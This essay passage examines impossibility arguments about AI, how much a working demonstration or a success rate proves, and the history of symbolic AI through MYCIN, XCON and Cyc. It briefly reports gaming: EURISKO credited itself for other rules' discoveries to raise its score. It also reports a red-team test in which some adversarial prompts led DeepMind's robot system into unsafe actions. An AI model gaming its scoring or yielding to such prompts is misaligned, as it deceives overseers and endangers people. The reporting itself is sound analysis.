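The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* went well beyond XOR. They covered networks with a middle layer of units, each taking input from some of the points in a picture, followed by a single weighted vote. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can't compute parity unless at least one middle unit takes input from every point. They also proved that if each unit takes input from at most a fixed number of points, the network can't determine whether the figure in a large picture is one connected piece.

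Many readers concluded that neural networks in general could not do these things, and the book helped to turn American funding agencies away from the field. But the theorems do not cover networks with several trained layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgement that extending the work to such networks would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Their guess was reasonable when nobody had a good way to train several layers, but by 1986 researchers had one, and small networks were learning XOR. Guerzhoy notes that the book also supports a broader reading, that networks of this kind could not handle complex functions at any size people could afford. The book does not prove this, and larger computers could make it false.

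Parity with many switches is still hard for neural networks to learn, as the failure with 30 switches in 2017 showed. Minsky and Papert had found a real weakness, but it was a mistake to assume that the tasks people wanted networks for, such as reading handwriting, were like parity.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is about arithmetic. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

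$$P=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate $e$ of 1% per token, the probability that a 1,000-token answer contains no errors is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the probability to 37%, but at 10,000 tokens it falls to about 0.005%. LeCun wrote in 2023 that better training could make $e$ smaller but could never eliminate the problem, and that the solution was to stop generating answers one token at a time.

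Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). When Fridman asked whether the training data would pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun answered that people's questions are so varied that training covers only the common ones. That is a reason to expect a high error rate on unusual questions, but it doesn't show that a model can't recover from an error.

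Recovering from errors makes a large difference. Suppose an answer on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and an answer on the wrong track has a 20% chance of getting back. The probability $q$ of being on the right track then settles where $0.01\,q=0.2\,(1-q)$. This gives $q=0.2/0.21$, or about 95%, both after 1,000 tokens and after a million.

Models can recover from errors especially well in mathematics, because programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in their language. Suppose a model has to write a 1,000-token proof consisting of 20 steps of 50 tokens each, with the same 1% error rate. Each step comes out right 60% of the time. If the model writes the proof straight through, the chance of success is again 0.00004. If Lean checks each step and the model rewrites the ones that fail, it needs about 1.65 attempts per step on average and finishes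 the proof in roughly 1,650 tokens, 65% more than it would need without errors.

AI systems wrote long proofs of this kind throughout 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A 10,000-token proof would be short for such a result, yet LeCun's formula, with a 1% error rate per token, gives it only about a 2 in $10^{44}$ chance of containing no errors. The proof exists, so at least one of the formula's assumptions doesn't hold for the system that wrote it.

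In the interview, LeCun conceded that a language model can generate many answers and select the best, but he called this "incredibly wasteful". He would prefer a system that improves an abstract plan of its answer before turning it into words. He may be right about the waste. According to Live Science, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, which would be a century of work for one agent. But this is an objection to the method's cost, which OpenAI could afford, and doesn't show that the capability is impossible.

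The argument is stronger where nothing checks the work. For example, no program can identify which paragraph of a business plan is wrong. If the chance of recovery falls from 20% to 1% per token, the answer is on the right track only half the time. LeCun still objects to token-by-token prediction. In a debate covered by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed out that language models solve mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. LeCun was less optimistic and argued that the models lack a basic understanding of physical reality.

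### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further than LeCun and offer a formal proof. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone could find it from data in a feasible time. They quote Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" in arguing against people who go from "possible in principle" to "inevitable soon".

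Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect flawless examples of situations and what people do in them. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, to produce a program within some size limit. The program only needs a reasonable chance of behaving like a person slightly more often than random choice would. For example, if 100 words out of 50,000 would be natural at some point in a conversation, random choice picks a natural one 0.2% of the time. The program has to beat that by at least $1/n^d$, where $n$ is the length of the description of the situation and $d$ is any fixed number.

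The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of zeros and ones with a label that is also 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given a standard assumption. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

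1. Suppose that a fast learning method, M, solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Run M on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. This is a fast solution to an intractable problem, so M can't exist.

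Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the error in what amounts to step 2. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it any strings and labels that a computer can generate quickly. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these, so there is no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a small, fast program can produce. Theorists have accepted this since the 1980s, and the secure cipher described earlier is an example.

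Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would apply equally well to tasks that computers have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step is still valid, and it follows that no network can learn to classify the photographs. The same steps would also prove that no method can learn to separate bright pictures from dark ones.

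To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, applied the same small detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs because a tyre looks much the same wherever it appears. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behaviour in general.

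A defender could look for parts of human behaviour that really are unlearnable, such as encrypting messages with a secret key. But Guerzhoy doesn't find a failure to learn such behaviour interesting, and a person without the key would fail too.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed online that the data in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate them quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows plenty of data that no person would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that Dr Ingenia's perfect data make the problem easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. This doesn't follow, because they also made the problem harder by requiring M to cope with any data.

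The theorem does count against the expectation that a general learning method will learn whatever people do, regardless of how human behaviour is structured. As a claim about human behaviour itself, it is hard to reconcile with existing systems. Language models choose a natural next word nearly every time, whereas random choice would do so 0.2% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that simple situations may be learnable and expect problems as situations become more complex. But language models usually predict the next word better when they have more of the preceding text.

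Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from the history of life. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here, or P equals NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Arguments about intractability assume that P does not equal NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Guerzhoy thinks doubting this assumption is more reasonable than believing in such luck.

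The argument that evolution produced language, so the problem must be tractable, gives an engineer less support than it seems to. Evolution may have been lucky, since nobody would be around to discuss the planets where language never appeared. Intractability is also about how fast the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, so success at one size doesn't contradict it. And evolution had no records of human behaviour to learn from, so it isn't an example of Dr Ingenia's method working.

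### Systems that nobody can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that mathematics can't adequately model the brain, partly because the brain and its surroundings are not ergodic. In an ergodic system, following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all possible players, money grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ times the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round, and almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly all their money.

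Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets will never follow the same distribution as its training data, and good results in training do not guarantee good results in use. They argue that simulating a brain would not help, because it would require describing about $10^{26}$ interacting particles and their surroundings, and even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events.

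People also learn only from the past and cope with new situations without any guarantee, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a machine will fail. A simulation that followed one course of events would be enough, since that is all any person does. The demand for a model of every particle assumes that a machine must copy the brain to match it, and Newcomb made the same assumption about birds. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can get the right model of the brain, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable with one. In Guerzhoy's terms, this is closest to a claim about learning.

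Landgrebe and Smith discount AI systems' test scores, with some reason. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. It also checked 138 of the problems that had given a strong model trouble and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Memorised solutions make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low, so the audit doesn't support the view that the models can't program. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models very effective for software engineering if people review the output carefully.

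### What a counterexample settles

One working system refutes a claim that no such system can exist, even if nobody has found the flaw in the argument for it. GPT-3's ability to add refuted the claim that no model trained purely on text could do so. Guerzhoy concluded that something had to be wrong with van Rooij's proof, or with how it represented the problem, because the proof would also have ruled out learning to classify ImageNet, which existing models can do.

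Refuting an impossibility proof does not show how to build a working system. Guerzhoy's reply removed a reason to think that learning human-like intelligence is hopeless, but it gave no method, budget or date for achieving it, and he says he hasn't proved the opposite. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates human-level language, the demonstration will probably come before any formal proof that it is possible.

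## What a working demonstration shows

In July 2026 Google DeepMind demonstrated a system that, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, could make a humanoid robot cross a room and tidy up. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists some of the success rates DeepMind published. With five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. Its success rate was 40% on a task with a ziplock bag and 32% on one with a dustpan. A video of the robot screwing in a bulb would prove that it can, but someone who bought the robot because of the video could expect it to fail nearly two times out of three.

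A working demonstration proves that a system performed a task at least once under the conditions shown. It does not establish how often the system succeeds or whether it works under other conditions.

### From one success to a success rate

Suppose we see a robot try a task once and succeed. By the usual statistical convention, we reject a possible success rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time, so one success in one trial rules out only rates below 5%. It rules out even less if the maker chose which trial to show. A robot with a 5% success rate has a $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and the maker could show only a successful one.

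Longer records are more informative, though less than people tend to expect. If a system has succeeded in all of $n$ trials, the highest failure rate $f$ that we can't reject satisfies

$$(1-f)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

At 95% confidence, 100 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a success rate as low as 74%.

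Small failure rates matter when a job has many steps. A step that succeeds 96% of the time succeeds 20 times in a row only $0.96^{20}=44\%$ of the time. The 96% comes from a trial of DeepMind's next robot model, which Parada (2026) introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. A humanoid running the model worked on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). If the 96% is a rate per bracket and mistakes are independent, the robot would fill fewer than half of its 20-bracket trays perfectly. If mistakes cluster, perhaps because one batch of brackets is oily, more trays would be perfect and a few would have many mistakes.

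A factory may need a success rate much higher than 96%. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, says that production managers want thousands of consecutive cycles at one station without an error that someone has to fix, because a dropped bracket stops the station and holds up the line. Even a 50% chance of completing 1,000 cycles without a failure requires a failure rate of about 1 in 1,440. Establishing that rate by the rule above would take about 4,300 consecutive cycles without a failure.

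Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of skills. However, the head of the company that makes the robot told reporters that a few weeks of extra training had improved the models a lot, and that they lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. Whether 96% is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure, and that rate is much more useful if a worker can reach over and straighten a bracket.

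METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a similar trade-off for software work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated this at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to over twenty. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Anthropic's model was therefore well ahead at the 50% success rate but slightly behind at 80%.

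Newer models handle much longer tasks, but a buyer still has to decide how reliably a model must complete tasks of a given length. A 50% success rate is fine if she can easily check the work, since she needs two attempts on average. But if she can't tell which results are wrong, a model that is right half the time may be worse than no model.

### From a toy setting to the world

SHRDLU, a famous toy demonstration in AI, is a program that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a simulated arm above a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A person typed instructions in English, such as to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box. SHRDLU turned the sentence into a procedure that searched the objects for blocks, compared their heights with that of the held block, and picked a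 taller one. It then planned the moves, which included putting down the held block and, if anything was sitting on the chosen block, moving that too. When asked why it had moved something, SHRDLU could trace the move back to the instruction that required it.

SHRDLU could work out what a phrase like "the one you are holding" meant because the blocks world was small enough for its memory to contain every fact about it. The transcripts impressed people, and reasonably so, but Winograd gave an example of a sentence that needs more than this. City councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because they fear violence. "They" obviously refers to the councillors, but if we replace "fear" with "advocate", it refers to the demonstrators. To see this, a program has to know something about councillors and demonstrators, and nobody had a complete list of such facts to give it. Winograd later became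 a critic of the whole approach.

Modern robots run into the same problem. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a company whose robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one very rough, high-friction carpet. Another company tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this had a huge effect on performance. The large majority of industrial robots now in use don't have to handle surprises by themselves because, according to Epoch AI, they follow a script or a remote human operator.

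A fair test can at least change the setting between practice and evaluation. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on that task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

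The 61% is an average over tasks on which the model's results varied widely. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every successful attempt to move a box to a shelf involved squeezing it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. This method works for a box but not for a sock. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

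The choice of tasks can decide which system looks best. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, briefly led a robotics test with 42 simulated tasks. It was weak at precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack, but excellent at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. According to Understanding Robots, a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

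Tasks become harder still when they are joined together. Robots' Last Exam, a test published on 28 November 2026, uses simulated cafés, shops and warehouses. According to *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese report on the results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate tasks, each starting from a prepared scene. It completed 5 of 16 full workflows when using grippers that could float freely. None of the nine models completed any workflow when they had to move a simulated robot body with real limits on its joints.

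Some of this drop is expected from multiplying the success rates of the steps. If a workflow has five steps, each with a success rate of 46 in 80, the chance of completing it is about 6%. A model with that completion rate would fail all 16 workflows about a third of the time. The rest of the drop may come from errors carrying over, because each step in a workflow starts from the previous step's results, including any mistakes.

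### When the first step is on the right road

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, thought that getting from doing something a little to doing it well was usually a much longer step than getting from not doing it at all to doing it a little. He complained that people throughout AI assumed the first step was the hard part and the rest was a matter of more work. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, took this up as the "first step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

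Bar-Hillel's example is about a boy looking for his toy box, which turns out to be "in the pen". An English reader knows that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so this must be a playpen. A program that only looks words up in a dictionary and applies rules of grammar can't choose between the two meanings. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that it would need something like a universal encyclopedia, which he thought was hopeless. Current language models get the sentence right because they were trained on huge amounts of text, not because they were given a larger dictionary. So he was right about the programs of his time but wrong about what machines would eventually do.

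Some early demonstrations do scale up. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and less than two years later they flew 24 miles in a machine of the same basic design. GPT-2 couldn't add, but GPT-3, the same kind of network with over a hundred times as many weights, could. A critic could reasonably have compared GPT-2 to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, but would have been wrong to predict that scaling it up wouldn't help.

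It helps to ask what separates the first step from the goal, and whether anyone has measured progress between them. A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon gets closer only until the tree ends. By early 2020, researchers had plotted language models' prediction errors against network size and the amount of data, and the errors fell smoothly over a very wide range. This was a reason to expect that a larger model would predict text better. Researchers couldn't use it to predict when a model would learn to add, so it supported a narrower claim than many enthusiasts made.

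People also overestimate how far off a capability is. One roboticist devised tasks meant to be beyond humanoid robots, including putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, which he thought would need a sense of touch. Robots with cameras and simple grippers did them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with that equipment, and that the answer was apparently to add more video demonstrations.

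### Proofs that have to work only once

A computer-checked proof closes almost all of these gaps. If a model fails 999 times and then produces a proof that Lean accepts, the theorem is proved just as well as if the model had succeeded on the first try, and nobody has to find the proof again. The proof also covers every case in the theorem, including those nobody has thought of, so the result isn't limited to a toy version. Mathematicians still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they care about, but they can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

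This is why the AI proofs of 2026 settled arguments so much faster than the robots did. But the proofs show only what the systems have done. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof establishes that AI agents could solve that problem. Whether the same agents would solve the next famous problem is again a question about their success rate, which can't be estimated well from one trial.

### When nobody has demonstrated it

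Sceptics often treat the lack of a demonstration as evidence that a system can't do something. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a demonstration would be if the system had the ability. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. If a test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, a failed test lowers our probability that the model has it from 50% to about 5%. If a less thorough test would reveal it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers our probability to about 41%.

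Many tests are closer to the lazy kind, because a model's results depend on the instructions and software that people give it. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls, and in 10 of 10 with controls that let it change speed and send several commands at once. Luck could play a part in samples this small, but if the controls made no difference, a gap in success rates this large would turn up only about 3% of the time. The median time also fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13.

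Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. The surrounding software also affects scores on puzzles. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with OpenAI's own software and 62.7% with the organisers' standard software. Someone who saw only the second score would have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond the model. The organisers also warn that even a perfect score on closed, predictable puzzles isn't proof of general intelligence, and the same caution applies to the game-playing programs that coding agents have written.

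Outsiders can also test only the models that companies let them use. According to the same article, OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Sometimes hardly anyone has tried to build the technology, as with the diamond-building tools in Drexler's exploratory engineering.

The absence of a demonstration is much stronger evidence when many capable people have tried hard and would profit from success. Companies have spent heavily on household robots, so the lack of one that reliably does the laundry is good evidence that nobody can build it yet at a sensible price. It is weaker evidence about what they will be able to build next year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI systems were reaching top scores within months on tests that their designers had expected to stay difficult for years. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly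 good at robotics* describes how, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could directly position a robot's gripper to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and slice cucumbers, though it paused for seconds between movements. A Yale doctoral student said that its abilities had "kind of shocked people" but that it was "not very useful" for the moment.

### When the claim is about a danger

We lose little by waiting to see a robot load a dishwasher before we believe it can, but the most convincing demonstration that an AI system could help an attacker shut down a hospital would be an attack in which it did.

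A 1% success rate makes a robot useless for ordinary work, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. DeepMind tested whether people could trick its robot system into dangerous actions, using 1,500 prompts written for the purpose. UA.News reports that the system behaved safely 98.8% of the time, which means that about 18 prompts worked. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of at least one success. Infobae puts the rate of safe behavior at 99.5%, which would still leave a 39% chance.

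Waiting for a demonstration is risky when precautions take longer to prepare than the danger takes to arrive. A hospital may need two years to replace its old computers. If attackers can use a new technique six months after its first demonstration, a hospital that waited for the demonstration is exposed for 18 months. The cost of a precaution should be compared with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, and refusing to act before a demonstration amounts to treating that probability as zero. A 2% chance of a $10 billion loss justifies spending up to $200 million to prevent it, if the precaution works.

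But the 2% needs a source. A government that acted on every danger nobody could rule out would run out of money and ban many useful things.

Partial demonstrations often supply the missing estimate. Physicists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. By the spring of 1939, experiments had shown that each split releases more than one neutron, which could go on to split other atoms. Nobody produced a chain reaction until December 1942, but Leo Szilard was already urging his colleagues to stop publishing their measurements, and in August 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about bombs. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, but in 1939 he could point to the step that most people had doubted. The government's first grant for the work was $6,000, which was a sensible amount for further research.

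AI researchers can test the most doubtful step of a feared attack on a copy of a computer network, or in a simulation with no real victims. A company that says its model can't do something dangerous should also have to show how hard it tried to make the model do it, with good instructions, suitable tools and many attempts. Even if the model fails all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could be 3%, which would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding within 23 tries.

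## What symbolic AI promised and what it built

In October 1975 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, received the Turing Award. Their lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in 1976, contains the classic statement of the idea behind symbolic AI. They proposed that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

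A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns, called symbols, and combines them into larger structures. It can also create, copy, change and delete those structures. A structure can stand for a thing in the world, such as a tyre, or for a process the machine can carry out, such as applying the rule that tyres are black. Newell and Simon pointed out that such a system closely resembles any general-purpose computer.

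They used "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if it is large enough, "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". This is a claim of possibility in principle, because they gave no way to find a suitable organisation. It is also very hard to deny. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*, wrote that sufficiency "is a given" for anyone who isn't a dualist or a mystic, because symbol systems can run any program. Sufficiency therefore doesn't favour hand-written rules over neural networks, and neither do the universality theorems for transformers and Prolog.

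Newell and Simon's claim of necessity was bolder. They expected analysis to show that any system with general intelligence is a physical symbol system. For researchers who believed this, the obvious next step was to work out the symbols and rules that people think with and program them into a computer. But that plan also assumes that people can state the rules and that a program can search through them fast enough to be useful, and neither assumption follows from the hypothesis.

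Newell and Simon said that the hypothesis could be false and that each new program was an experiment. By 1976 researchers had been running such experiments for twenty years and had often publicly predicted when they would succeed.

### Early predictions and two reports

Early results gave them reason for optimism. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw's program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. The next year Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open for about sixty years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man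 can do.

Machine translation had a similar start. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English with 250 words and six grammar rules. One of the organisers thought translation in important fields might be working within three to five years. The American government spent about $20 million on the research and then asked a committee, ALPAC, to assess it. ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. Most of the funding ended after the report.

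In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council that funded much of it. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the same growth in possibilities that makes exhaustive search infeasible in chess. It can make a method that works on a toy problem fail on a slightly larger one. The British government then limited its support to a few universities. Lighthill was right about the programs he reviewed, but the explosion affects blind search, and AI researchers already knew they needed knowledge to guide the search.

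### Expert systems

In the 1970s researchers tried supplying that knowledge for one narrow subject at a time. An expert system is a program containing rules that its builders collect by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule says that if a bacterium is round, grows in clumps and keeps a particular stain, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is staphylococcus. If another rule gives evidence of strength 0.4 for the same conclusion, MYCIN closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty:

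$$0.7+0.4\times(1-0.7)=0.82$$

In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had chosen them. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, so MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80. That gap is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but its performance was clearly comparable to theirs. Doctors never used it in ordinary practice, partly because a consultation took half an hour of typing.

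XCON was a commercial success. From 1980 it checked orders for the computer maker DEC, working out which cables, cabinets and circuit boards each customer's machine needed. It got well over 90% of orders right, and by one estimate it saved the company $40 million a year. But the rules had to change whenever the products did. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's engineers were changing roughly half of them every year.

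These systems also could not detect when a question fell outside their subject. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, liked to tell how he had described his rusty car to a medical program. When he answered that the car had reddish spots, the program diagnosed measles.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had much larger ambitions for its Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. The ministry planned to build computers that ran logical rules in parallel, at 100 million to a billion inference steps a second, and to use them for conversation, translation and understanding pictures. The engineers reached the lower end of the speed target, but the project never produced the machines for conversation and translation. By then, ordinary computers had become so fast that few customers wanted special hardware for logic.

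### Why Lenat wanted to enter common sense by hand

American companies responded to the Fifth Generation project by setting up a joint research centre in Austin, Texas, where Lenat started Cyc in 1984. He had already built two programs meant to make discoveries by themselves. AM, his doctoral project, began with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics for finding interesting new ones. It found prime numbers, then stopped finding new ideas and went back to elementary arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent heuristics. One of these quickly earned nearly the highest possible score. Lenat investigated and found that it worked by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good. EURISKO also eventually stopped finding new ideas.

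Lenat decided that learning programs stall because they know too little. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that people cope with surprises by falling back on general knowledge or by drawing analogies with distant subjects, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an invading army. They argued that a program with enough knowledge could do the same, and would also learn faster because it could treat each new fact as a variation on something it already knew.

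Lenat and colleagues planned to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, along with the common sense that its writers took for granted. Most articles were a paragraph long and one person could encode about a paragraph a day, so they estimated 150 person-years of work. The plan was much closer to an engineering claim than anything in Newell and Simon's lecture, since it included a team, a method, a timetable of about ten years and a criterion for failure. The first milestone was to encode one article of each of about 400 kinds. If that wasn't within reach after a few years, they wrote, it would be time to rethink the whole project.

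The estimate depended heavily on a guess that the number of new common-sense concepts required per article would fall from dozens in 1985 to about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles. At two dozen concepts per article, 30,000 articles would need 720,000, compared with 3,000 at 0.1.

### How Cyc reasons

One of the team's test cases was a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon, though neither sentence says so. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation, the knowledge behind the inference looks like this:

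```
(saddenedBy Wellington DeathOfNapoleon)
(implies (saddenedBy ?X ?E) (awareOf ?X ?E))
(implies (awareOf ?X ?E) (aliveAfter ?X ?E))
```

The first line is a fact. The other two are rules, in which ?X stands for any person and ?E for any event. The fact fits the condition of the first rule if ?X is Wellington and ?E is Napoleon's death, so the program adds the conclusion that Wellington was aware of the death. That new fact fits the second rule, so the program concludes that Wellington was alive afterwards. The program can also work backwards from a question by looking for rules whose conclusions would answer it and then checking their conditions.

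The rules above don't explain how Wellington heard the news. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to know. So the team added a rule that people publicise news about the famous, especially to their rivals. They then added that people pass on news out of curiosity and a wish to seem important, and to support this they entered a tree of human goals.

Entering a single sentence could be just as laborious. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in an encyclopedia's statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. These included small compared with a metre stick, small compared with other water birds' wings, and small in proportion to the body by the standards of water birds. The last meaning was intended, and the person entering the fact had to recognise this and choose the matching form.

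Most common-sense rules also have exceptions. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is wrong during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats a rule as true by default and stores it in a context, a set of statements that share assumptions, such as there being enough light to see. Lenat's team tried attaching numbers like MYCIN's to the rules but stopped because dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules could not keep them consistent.

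Chaining rules is mechanical but can be very slow. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat credited philosophers with working out, a century or more ago, how a procedure can draw every conclusion that follows from a set of statements. Doing this quickly enough was a separate problem, and his team solved much of it by writing more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each fast on one kind of question. By 2007, Cyc ran faster without its most general reasoning program, and the team later switched that program off.

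### The predictions and the totals

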